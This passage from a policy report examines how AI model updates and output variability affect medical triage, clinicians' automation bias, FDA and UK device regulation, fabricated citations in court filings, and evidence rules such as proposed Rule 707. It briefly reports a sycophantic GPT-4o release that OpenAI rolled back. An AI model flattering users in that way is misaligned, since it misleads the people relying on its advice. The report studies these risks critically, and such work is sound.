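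The researchers randomly assigned the participants to four groups. Three groups used chatbots, one running on GPT-4o, one on Llama 3 and one on Command R+, which searches the web. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each participant completed one or two scenarios, and each group produced 600 responses.

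Only 43.0% of all responses named the right next step, and no chatbot group differed significantly from the control group on this measure. Fewer than 34.5% of the chatbot users' responses named a relevant medical condition, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

The models did better without the participants, naming a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and the right next step 56.3% of the time when given the full scenario. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message was incomplete. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but participants named one in their answers only about half as often.

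A provider could easily miss these problems when testing a new version. The models' scores on matching medical exam questions poorly predicted how well people did when using the models. The researchers also replaced the participants with a model playing the patient, and its results varied much less than people's. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right next step or all ten chose a wrong one.

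#### The same headache, opposite advice

Two participants who used GPT-4o were given the same scenario, a life-threatening bleed around the brain (subarachnoid haemorrhage). Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model told one of them to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

Bean and colleagues call the two messages very similar, but only one participant said the headache had come on suddenly. Sudden onset is an important warning sign of this kind of bleed, so that message warranted a more urgent response. Recommending a dark room to the other participant was still unjustified, because a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis. A doctor would have asked how the headache began. Chance may also have played a part, and sending each message to the model twenty times would show how much.

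OpenAI told NPR that the trial used an older version of ChatGPT and that it has since corrected some of the problems, according to KIOS. Newer models may well do better, but higher exam scores wouldn't show this, since the trial found that such scores poorly predict results with real users. The participants also weren't ill, and someone in severe pain might describe their symptoms better or worse than they did. The trial measured error and sensitivity to wording, but not whether the same message got a different answer at a later date.

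### The Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested whether OpenAI's health service treats conditions as less urgent than they are, an error called under-triage. The team, mostly at Mount Sinai in New York, wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and the other with added findings such as laboratory results. They made 16 variants of each text by changing the patient's race and sex, adding a reassuring remark from family or friends, or adding an obstacle such as lack of transport. ChatGPT Health had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks or within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department.

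ChatGPT Health under-triaged 33 of the 64 emergency responses (52%), recommending a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. All 64 came from only two scenarios, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In an extra test of stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, it sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Combining the two sets would lower the under-triage rate to 17%, so the 52% depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers chose. ChatGPT Health also made the opposite error, advising 65% of the patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor, though it sent none of them to the emergency department.

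In some of the results, the advice changed although the medical facts did not. According to the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 5 of the 16 variants of the ketoacidosis case with laboratory results. It under-triaged one of the eight variants with a white patient and four of the eight with a Black patient. This is weak evidence of racial bias, because a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 28% of the time and race had no significant effect in the study as a whole. The researchers ran each variant only once, so the differences may also be ordinary variation between runs.

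The pattern was clearer for the crisis banner, which links to a suicide helpline. For a patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 variants without laboratory results, but in none when the researchers added normal results. A normal blood test doesn't make someone with suicidal thoughts safer, but pasting one into the chat might have removed the link to the helpline.

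#### OpenAI's reply and a partial replication

OpenAI's spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The company also told Gizmodo that real users and the chatbot often ask follow-up questions that can change the assessment. The Mount Sinai prompt required the chatbot to give its recommendation as a single letter, even if it would normally ask for more information.

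*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this format matters. The researchers gave the original cases to six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On the four texts behind the 52% figure, the models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original prompt. When the researchers rewrote the cases as ordinary messages and let the models answer freely, the rate was 50%. When the models had to answer the same messages with one letter, it was 21%.

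The free answers were less dangerous than the 50% figure suggests. Every answer that counted as under-triage still advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and many told the patient to go to the emergency department if, for example, their blood sugar was high. A physician who reviewed some of the answers also disagreed that the asthma patient needed to go to the emergency department. The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health endangers its users. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test that service, so their figures don't show that it is safe.

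Their findings also suggest that a harmless-looking change in answer format can alter advice. On a different asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers but in only 4 of 25 when it had to choose a letter. If a clinic replaced its chatbot's written advice with a set of urgency buttons, the same model could give patients different recommendations.

Newer models still make some of these errors. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested models on respiratory questions and found under-triage rates of 4.7% for ChatGPT-5.5, 9.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 13.3% for Grok 4.1. Among the 50 high-risk questions, the rates were 8%, 16% and 22%. A model's stated confidence doesn't help users find the errors. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots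 rated their confidence as high for all 23 under-triaged emergencies and for 95.6% of all answers that included a rating.

Like the Oxford trial, these tests measure error and sensitivity to wording or format, not change over time. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health on three days in January 2026, and they warn that updates may change its behaviour.

### Whether clinicians catch wrong advice

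Having a clinician review the model's output before it affects a patient should lower $m$, the share of errors that nobody catches. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers in Pakistan tested this with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

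Physicians given sound suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given some flawed ones scored 73.3%. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the errors lowered scores on the other three by about 23 percentage points. The physicians were free to ignore ChatGPT, but about 70% of each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial was small and used written cases, but these physicians had more training in AI than many doctors do.

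A study of mammograms more closely resembles a sudden change in a trusted tool. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 scans alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows the share of scans the radiologists rated correctly.

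| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment doesn't show how much the ten correct suggestions at the start contributed, because it compared correct suggestions with wrong ones. It also used images and an invented system with a high error rate, so the percentages don't apply directly to written advice.

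A doctor may agree with a wrong AI suggestion without having relied on it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 consultations that 13 family doctors held with a simulated patient. An AI assistant listened to all of them but showed its suggestions in only some. When its suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see it, and 38.8% if the doctor couldn't. Many of those errors would therefore have happened anyway. The 17-point difference suggests over-reliance but wasn't statistically significant.

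### What patients and doctors would use instead

The evidence that AI assistants help doctors is promising but mixed. In the same simulation, the correct diagnosis was among the doctors' top three 74.6% of the time with the assistant's help, up from 62.3% without it. But one of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant, and the unassisted doctors couldn't use reference works or the internet, which they would have in a real clinic. Cusacovich and colleagues also cite an earlier randomized trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' reasoning compared with conventional resources.

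Without a chatbot, patients may turn to a search engine or a relative, or get no advice at all. In the Oxford trial, the control group wasn't significantly better than the chatbot users at choosing the next step, so taking the chatbots away might not have led to safer decisions. Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, encourages patients to use these tools and told NPR that their advice is better than what "you would get from your second cousin". Access to such advice matters most to people who can't afford a doctor.

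Many uses also carry less risk than deciding whether to go to hospital. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* lists explaining medical jargon, summarising test results and preparing questions for a doctor. According to KIOS, Adam Rodman, a hospital doctor and researcher at Harvard, recommends using a chatbot before or after an appointment but advises against using one to judge an emergency. A changed answer is less dangerous when the patient is about to see a doctor, who can correct it.

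Health regulators try to control changes to AI tools, but only for tools that count as medical devices. Banning updates altogether would be a poor response because it would preserve old errors along with old strengths.

### Which tools the FDA treats as devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded several kinds of software, including administrative software, many electronic health records and some decision support. Decision support is exempt if it meets four conditions:

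- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's history or a treatment guideline.
- It gives its recommendations to health professionals, not patients.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

A program that suggests a diagnosis to a doctor and explains which findings and guidelines support it may meet all four conditions. A program that reads X-rays fails the first. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance to say it would not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

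The exemption is based on the assumption that clinicians will catch a recommendation's errors if they can review the reasons for it. The trial in Pakistan casts doubt on this, because its physicians did worse with flawed advice even though they had training and other sources. Clinicians also can't tell from reviewing a recommendation that the tool gave a different one last month. The vendor of an exempt tool can replace the model behind it without the FDA's permission.

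Tools that only transcribe or summarise a consultation also generally fall outside the device rules, because they record care rather than recommend it. The hypothetical tool that dropped a penicillin allergy would therefore get no FDA review before or after its update. If it began suggesting diagnoses, the four conditions would apply to that function.

### How a predetermined change control plan works

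A device maker normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is slow for makers who want to retrain their AI software often. In December 2022, Congress gave makers another option, the predetermined change control plan. A maker describes future changes in its application, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again.

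In its December 2024 guidance on AI devices, the FDA asks for a three-part plan for changes. The description of modifications lists the planned changes and their limits. The modification protocol sets out the data, the retraining method, the tests each new version must pass, and how the update will reach users. The impact assessment compares the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

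An imaginary device uses nurses' notes to rate how urgently hospital staff should see each patient. Its plan allows the company to retrain the model every three months on notes from similar hospitals. Before it goes into use, each new version must recognise at least 380 of 400 emergencies in a test set that the company didn't use for training. Offering the device to patients at home would change its intended use, so the company would have to apply to the FDA again.

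A pass mark for the total number of correct answers can hide new errors, as described earlier under churn. Suppose the current version recognises 384 emergencies, including all 12 severe asthma attacks. A new version could recognise 388, miss all 12 asthma attacks and still pass. The company could prevent this by setting a separate pass mark for each dangerous condition and limiting how many of the current version's correct answers the new version may get wrong.

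The plan is also harder to follow if the device runs on another company's model, because that company could point an alias to a different model version, or change another part of the service, before the device maker has tested the result.

#### What the FDA asks after release

Device makers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to, generally within 30 days of learning of them. They must also report malfunctions that would likely cause such harm if they happened again. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the maker, and serious injuries to the maker, within ten working days. The FDA's quality rules also require makers to review and verify design changes before using them. Under the 2024 guidance, makers of devices with a change control plan should also explain how they will monitor performance and tell users about updates.

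These reports depend on someone suspecting the device. A stopped infusion pump is obviously faulty, but a wrong urgency rating can look like a reasonable judgment. Staff would also need to have kept the output and know which version produced it. Even if the maker reports on time, more patients could be injured first. In the invented hospital with one injury every five days, six more patients could be injured between the maker learning of the first injury and the 30-day deadline.

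### Why general chatbots mostly fall outside

Heavy use for health questions doesn't by itself make a chatbot a medical device. The FDA's definition depends on intended use, and providers offer general chatbots for writing, coding and many other purposes. OpenAI and Anthropic also say people should not use their health features for diagnosis.

A disclaimer doesn't settle whether the FDA's device rules apply, because the agency can also consider a company's advertising and the design of its product. ChatGPT Health is a harder case than a general chatbot. Ramaswamy and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying it is designed to "recommend how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician", which is close to triage. The exemption for decision support can't cover it, because that exemption applies only to recommendations for professionals. However, under its policy on medical apps, the FDA doesn't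 intend to enforce device rules against apps that use a checklist of symptoms to suggest possible conditions and when to consult a doctor. A model that can read a person's medical records and answer almost any question does far more than a checklist, so it is doubtful how well that policy fits.

As a result, the tools that can reach the most patients with a single change generally have no FDA-authorised plan for making changes. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that consumer health AI may need a safety evaluation before release, as medical devices do. That evaluation would test only the first version, so later versions would need their own rules. Those rules should let a provider withdraw a bad update immediately. If OpenAI had needed a long review before restoring the old GPT-4o in April 2025, the sycophantic version would have stayed in use for longer.

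### How the United Kingdom compares

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) also starts from the maker's intended purpose. It said in 2023 that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims for it, but that a model a developer adapts for a medical purpose is likely to be one. Pye (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds* that ChatGPT Health wasn't available in the UK in February 2026.

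The two countries differ more on tools that draft notes. NHS England's guidance of April 2025 says software that only turns speech into text is probably not a device, but software that uses generative AI to summarise a consultation probably is. The tool that dropped the penicillin allergy would therefore probably count as a device in England. But it might belong to Class I, the lowest-risk category, where makers generally declare their own compliance without an outside check before release.

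The deadlines for reporting harm are also shorter. Since June 2025, makers of devices in Great Britain have had to report most serious incidents within 15 days, and deaths within 10. In 2023, the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada agreed on guiding principles for predetermined change control plans, including that a plan should keep changes within the device's original intended use. NHS safety standards also require hospitals to assess the clinical risks of a health IT system before using it and to reassess them when the system changes. A hospital can reassess the risks only if it knows about the change, and it gets no notice of a silent update.

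## How a change can harm litigants and courts, and what legal rules require

Health regulators can make approval of a device depend on how its maker plans to change it. Courts do nothing similar for legal tools. Their rules apply to the people who use the tools. Lawyers are responsible for what they file, judges for what they sign, and parties for the evidence they offer. This works well when someone can compare the output with something fixed, such as a published judgment, but less well when the output is an opinion that the same tool might not give again.

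### Lawyers' research and drafting

A changed answer does the most harm when nobody can undo its effects. In US federal courts, a party usually has thirty days to appeal in a civil case, but a convicted defendant has only fourteen. If an update makes a research tool give the civil deadline for a criminal case, a defence lawyer who relies on it may file on day twenty, and the client could lose the appeal whatever its merits.

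A fabricated citation, meaning a reference to a case, statute or quotation that doesn't exist, should be easier to catch because the lawyer can look it up. But lawyers may check fewer citations after a tool has performed well. Suppose a firm checks every citation for three months, finds none invented, and then starts checking only two of the twenty in each brief. If an update makes the tool invent one of the twenty, a random check of two will miss it in 90% of briefs, and those briefs will reach the court with a false citation.

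#### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over an injury on a flight from El Salvador to New York in August 2019. He filed his complaint in February 2022, after the two-year limit set by the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. His lawyers argued that the airline's bankruptcy had suspended that limit, and they supported this with judgments that ChatGPT had invented.

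Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, counts seven nonexistent cases in the brief, while Restrepo and colleagues count six. The reference given for one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, led to a different case. The brief also named a real judge, Patrick Higginbotham, as a member of the panel that supposedly decided *Varghese*.

When Avianca's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, Mata's lawyers filed affidavits vouching for them. Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned Mata's lawyers in June 2023 for acting in bad faith. Restrepo and colleagues point out that the sanctions depended less on the use of ChatGPT than on what the lawyers did after they had good reason to doubt it.

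#### Fletcher v. Experian

*Fletcher*, decided in February 2026 by the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, involved errors that were harder to spot. A lawyer had filed a reply brief containing 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements of law or fact. She attributed 15 of the quotations to real judgments and the other to her opponent's brief, so someone who looked up only the case names would have found nothing wrong. One of the misstatements was that an earlier court had reversed a sanction that it had upheld.

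The lawyer first told the court that she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases. The judges searched the free databases she named and found none of the quotations. Two other products she named were generative AI tools. She then admitted using AI, but only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs. The court didn't believe her. It concluded that AI had written much or all of the brief, that she had checked none of it, and that she had probably used AI to write her explanation too. It fined her $2,500 and said that the penalty would probably have been lighter if she had been candid.

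#### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a worldwide database of court decisions about content invented by AI. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025, with about 90% of the decisions written that year. By 4 June 2026 the total had grown by more than five a day to 1,545, according to TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Elrod's figure from the same database, 239 in February 2026, is lower because she counts only lawyers in the United States, not judges or people who represent themselves.

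The database can't include false citations that nobody noticed, so the true number is higher. Some of the growth may come from judges checking citations more closely. Because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, the count doesn't show how often the tools fail or whether they fail more often than before.

Appeals courts have seen several such cases this year. Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations* describes *Whiting v. City of Athens*, in which two Tennessee lawyers filed more than 24 fake citations. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* covers another case, in which a lawyer admitted that ChatGPT had produced seven fake citations.

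#### Whether these cases show a sudden change

In their simulation of *Mata*, described earlier, Restrepo and colleagues put all the lawyer's requests into a single prompt and treat the fabrication as a shift partway through the response.

The real conversation in *Mata* was different. Judge Castel's opinion, unusually, describes the lawyer's prompts. He first asked ChatGPT to argue that the bankruptcy had paused the time limit, and it discussed the law in general terms without citing any cases. ChatGPT invented cases after he asked for case law, for specific holdings and then for more cases. The output did get worse, but the lawyer had asked for something new each time. A model asked for judgments supporting a weak argument may invent them simply because it has few or no real ones to offer. A tipping point could still have occurred within one of the later replies, but the opinion doesn't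 show that it did.

*Fletcher* provides even less evidence. The court never saw the prompts and couldn't establish which tool had produced the quotations. Its opinion doesn't identify where in the brief each one appeared, so readers can't tell from it whether the errors came late. The brief twice attributes the same invented sentence, about separating the fees for frivolous and non-frivolous claims, to the same judgment. That repetition is consistent with Chakrabarti's account, in which a model builds on its own earlier error, but also with a lawyer pasting the sentence in twice.

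A steady error rate is enough to explain most of these cases, even if the tool never changed. In a 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Magesh and colleagues found that legal research tools that retrieve real documents still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. If errors are independent and occur in 17% of answers, a lawyer who asks ten questions has an 84% chance of getting at least one bad answer.

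To detect a sudden change, a court would need the full conversation, the model version and repeated runs of the same prompts. It has little reason to collect this evidence, because the lawyer is responsible for the brief either way. A lawyer can rarely prove that the tool worked correctly a month earlier, and this would be a weak defence even if true.

Restrepo and colleagues argue that their theory makes fabrication foreseeable, which would weaken the excuse that a lawyer couldn't have known. Courts already reject that excuse without relying on physics. Elrod points to years of news stories, training courses and judicial warnings. The theory could matter more in a claim against a company that sells a legal tool. Restrepo and colleagues mention a New York trial court that let claims about the design of an algorithm proceed against ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, but they accept that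 the law on faulty AI legal research is unsettled. A firm with records showing that its vendor had replaced the model without notice would have a more concrete complaint than a firm relying on a formula.

Their practical advice is sound whichever explanation is right. A lawyer who checks only the first few paragraphs will miss later errors, so someone must check every citation and quotation. Even that won't reveal that an update has made a tool stop mentioning the leading case against the client, because every citation in its memo may be real. It also won't reveal an unstable conclusion, like those in the study of 500 appeals.

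### Judges' own use

Judges have used language models to help interpret legal texts, and one of them has written about how to treat answers that vary. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), the insurance case mentioned earlier, Judge Kevin Newsom found the dictionary definitions of "landscaping" unsatisfying, so he had a clerk ask ChatGPT. Colorado Lawyer (2026) reports that he found its answer "less nutty than I had feared". The dispute was routine, according to Greenberg Traurig's *11th Circuit Concurrence Makes 'Modest Proposal'*, and his views appeared in a concurrence, a separate opinion that doesn't bind other courts. As quoted in AEI's *The Judiciary, Generative AI, and Ordinary Meanings*, he suggested only that judges consider models as "additional datapoints" alongside dictionaries and the usual rules of interpretation.

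#### The question Newsom asked twice

Newsom returned to the subject that September in *United States v. Deleon* (Eleventh Circuit, 2024). Deleon had pointed a gun at a cashier during a robbery, and the trial court increased his sentence for having "physically restrained" a victim. Newsom thought the phrase didn't fit, since Deleon had not touched or tied up the cashier. But Newsom knew of no reputable dictionary that defined the whole phrase.

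Newsom asked the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o, for its ordinary meaning. The reply described limiting someone's movement by physical force or a device, such as handcuffs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a similar answer. He then asked Claude the same question again, and its second answer was shorter and organised differently. He wrote that the variation "initially spooked me".

So he tried what he called a "mini experiment", in which he put the same query to the models many times (Greenberg Traurig's *‘Sequel’ Concurrence on AI Use in Legal Interpretation* (2024) describes it). The National Law Review sets out two reasons why he ended up reassured. First, the default settings of many models are designed to introduce some variety. Second, if a judge could ask every speaker of American English for the ordinary meaning of "physically restrained", they wouldn't all use the same words,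 but their answers would share a "common core", as the models' answers did.

This is a good reply to the complaint that the wording changed. Two dictionaries also define the same word differently, and nobody thinks that makes them useless. The models' answers did not affect Deleon's sentence, because Newsom agreed that precedent required the court to uphold it.

That reply is weaker when the result can change. Newsom asked for a definition, which leaves room for harmless differences. A trial judge is more likely to ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether pointing a gun at a cashier counts as physical restraint. If a model outputs "yes" in 80% of runs, the differences between runs aren't minor, because they decide whether the defendant's sentence goes up.

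Running one model a thousand times also differs from surveying a thousand speakers, because each speaker has separate experience of the language, while every run uses the same weights. More runs give a better estimate of what that model tends to answer, but if the model has learned a distorted picture of usage, they won't bring that estimate closer to what people mean.

Because Newsom repeated an identical question, he also couldn't detect sensitivity to wording. Purushothama and colleagues found such sensitivity in their insurance test, though mostly in models with less training than the ones he used. *Extraordinary Meaning* (2025), an article about his two concurrences, concludes that practical problems make it undesirable for courts to adopt the method widely for now. It predicts that judges will use models anyway and recommends good practice for those who do.

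None of this addresses version changes. Newsom named both models and printed their answers, which is more than most users would record. But neither name identifies a single version, although the opinion's date rules out the later release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anyone who asks ChatGPT his question today is using a different system, so a different answer wouldn't show that he misreported his results.

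#### Orders that courts withdrew in 2025

In July 2025, two federal trial judges withdrew or replaced orders that contained serious errors. In New Jersey, Judge Julien Neals withdrew an opinion in a shareholders' lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix after a lawyer pointed out false quotations and misstated outcomes. In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate replaced a temporary order blocking a state law on diversity programmes in education. The first version named parties who weren't in the case and misquoted the law.

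The judges explained what had happened in letters that Senator Charles Grassley published that October. An intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT for research, against the judge's policy. One of Wingate's clerks had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Both judges said the drafts had gone out before the usual checks.

The letters describe failures of supervision, and nothing in them suggests that ChatGPT or Perplexity had changed. As with the lawyers' briefs, no public record shows whether they had. The two episodes show that a court's internal review can miss false statements, including some that the parties noticed quickly. A less obvious error, such as a slightly different legal test, might well have gone unnoticed.

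#### Like cases and reasons on appeal

People in the same position expect a court to treat them alike, but when a court's tool changes, the result can depend on the date. For example, a court might use a model to suggest which applicants should have their fees waived. The model might recommend a waiver for 70 of every 100 borderline applicants in March, but for only 55 after an update. At least 15 in every 100 would then get a different recommendation because they applied later. The judge can overrule the model, but no applicant can see the pattern, and the judge may not see it either.

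Judges also disagree with one another, and the same judge may be stricter on some days than on others. But a court can publish a new policy and let people argue against it, while a provider's update may change outcomes in several courts at once without anyone having decided to change them.

A second problem is that an appeal may not reveal an error caused by a change in a model. US appeals courts decide questions of law afresh, so an unstable reading of a statute does limited damage there. They give more deference to a trial judge's findings of fact and to choices within the judge's discretion. If a judge relies on a model's summary of a 2,000-page record, and the summary leaves out a witness whom last month's version would have included, the judge's written reasons may still look complete. The appeal judges would have to know that the summary existed, and what it contained, to see how the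 witness was left out.

In the Mississippi case, the court removed the original order from its public docket, and Grassley asked Wingate to restore it so that people could see what had changed. If a court can remove an order from public view, the AI output behind it is even less likely to remain available.

### Machine output offered as evidence

US courts can already test an AI tool that an expert witness relies on. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires the party calling the expert to show that the testimony rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. The rules leave a gap for testimony from people who aren't experts. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, gives the example of a police officer who tells a jury that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. No rule squarely prevents this, according to his abstract, quoted in *Bellin on Evidence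 Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026).

A change of version causes the most direct unfairness with this kind of evidence, because the other side must be able to test it. For example, a patient sues a doctor and offers an AI report concluding that the doctor missed a diagnosis. Eight months later the doctor's lawyers give the same records to the same service, and it finds nothing wrong. The service may have changed, the answer may vary by chance, or the lawyers may have entered the records differently.

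If the patient's side kept the exact input and used a dated snapshot of the model that is still available, an expert can separate these explanations. If the old snapshot finds a missed diagnosis in 19 of 20 runs and the new one in 4 of 20, the version matters a great deal, and the parties would then argue about which is more accurate. If both find it in about 12 of 20, the original report favoured the patient largely by chance. But nobody can run this test if the patient's side used an ordinary chatbot or if the provider has since retired the snapshot, which can easily happen before a lawsuit ends.

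#### Proposed Rule 707

The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed Rule 707 to close the gap for witnesses who aren't experts. The rule would apply Rule 702's standards for expert testimony to machine output offered without an expert. The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, with the Department of Justice opposed, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Two hearings and more than 70 written comments followed (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026)).

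The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, feared that the rule would cover routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage. Others thought the rule too narrow because it wouldn't apply if a party denied having used AI. Some worried about the cost of experts for litigants with little money. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) records that a few commentators saw no existing problem to fix, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar said that the problem was already occurring, especially in criminal cases.

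In May 2026 the committee revised the text but didn't send it forward. The new draft refers to "artificial intelligence" instead of "machine-generated" evidence. A party offering such evidence would have to give notice and would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system produced it. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

Two suggestions in the draft's explanatory note bear on tools that change. One is that judges consider whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances similar to the case at hand. The other is that they look at what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether the output "can be reproduced or audited". A judge could use either point to ask about versions, since a test of one version is weak evidence about the next. But neither the draft nor the note mentions a change of version, and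 a party could truthfully offer a favorable validation study of a model that the provider had replaced before the tool produced the output in question.

The note also suggests that an opponent might attack the output by showing earlier inconsistencies, much as a lawyer would with a witness who had told a different story before. Repeated runs would provide evidence of such inconsistencies. But if the service has changed since it produced the output, the inconsistencies may come from the new version and prove nothing about the old one.

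In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* estimated that no version of the rule could take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. The committee heard from outside experts on 15 October, and Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that they struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from the ordinary use of software. The draft's definition doesn't help much because it covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives.

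Bellin would use the hearsay rule instead. A witness generally can't repeat what another person said outside court to prove that it was true, partly because the other side can't cross-examine that person. Bellin proposes extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, so that the rule's existing exceptions for statements that courts have reason to trust would also apply. Furman reports that the committee considers hearsay a poor fit because nobody can cross-examine a machine. Bellin's approach would stop the police officer in his example more simply than Rule 707 would, but it wouldn't by itself establish which version of the AI had made the statement.

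### What the rules require in late 2026

Most of the rules that apply to lawyers are older than ChatGPT. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which states adopt in their own forms, lawyers must be competent (Rule 1.1) and diligent (Rule 1.3), must not knowingly make false statements to a court (Rule 3.3), and must supervise colleagues and assistants (Rules 5.1 and 5.3). Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing also certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the claims. These duties apply "no matter the tools attorneys use", in the words of a court quoted in AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle*.

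Courts also consider the circumstances when deciding whether to impose sanctions for false citations. Restrepo and colleagues contrast *Mata* with *United States v. Cohen*, in which the court found no bad faith and imposed no sanctions.

The duty of competence comes closest to dealing with updates. An official comment on Rule 1.1 says lawyers should keep up with changes in the law and its practice, including the benefits and risks of relevant technology. The association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies this to generative AI and warns that lawyers need to keep updating their understanding of these tools because the tools develop quickly.

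The same opinion says that a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts needn't necessarily read them all if she has already tested the tool on a smaller set and found the summaries accurate. That is sensible if the tool stays the same. But if the provider silently replaces the model between the test and the main job, she will have followed the opinion's example and still have no evidence about the model that wrote the summaries. The opinion doesn't tell her to check that the version is the same.

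#### Certification and disclosure

The Fifth Circuit considered a rule requiring lawyers to certify either that they hadn't used generative AI or that a human had checked its output. It decided against the rule after receiving 13 public comments, many of which argued that existing duties were enough. In *Fletcher*, Elrod stands by that decision even though she says the problem is getting worse. The committee responsible for Rule 11 was due to discuss an AI certification on 21 October 2026, and Baker Botts reports that the committee's agenda papers advised against one.

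Other courts have added requirements. UNC Law Library mentions a state court rule that requires filings to include verification that the authorities exist and the citations are accurate. According to Restrepo and colleagues, the federal court for the Northern District of Texas requires a brief prepared with generative AI to disclose this on its first page under a set heading. Such a notice may prompt the judge and the other side to check more carefully, but it would not reveal whether the model had changed since the lawyer's firm tested it.

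#### Guidance for judges, and other countries

The US federal judiciary issued interim guidance in July 2025 that cautions judges against delegating decisions to AI and advises them to verify its output. The judiciary in England and Wales first published guidance in December 2023 and most recently updated it in October 2025. It makes judges personally responsible for material produced in their name, and it describes chatbots as a poor way to find new information that a judge can't verify independently. That advice limits the harm from any kind of error, but it includes no recommendation to note which version of the AI was used or to keep the output.

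*Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reported on 3 November that an Ontario committee's draft rules cover both AI-generated evidence and deepfakes (fabricated recordings or images), and that the text was due that month.

| Rule or guidance | Status | What it requires | Does it address a change of version? |
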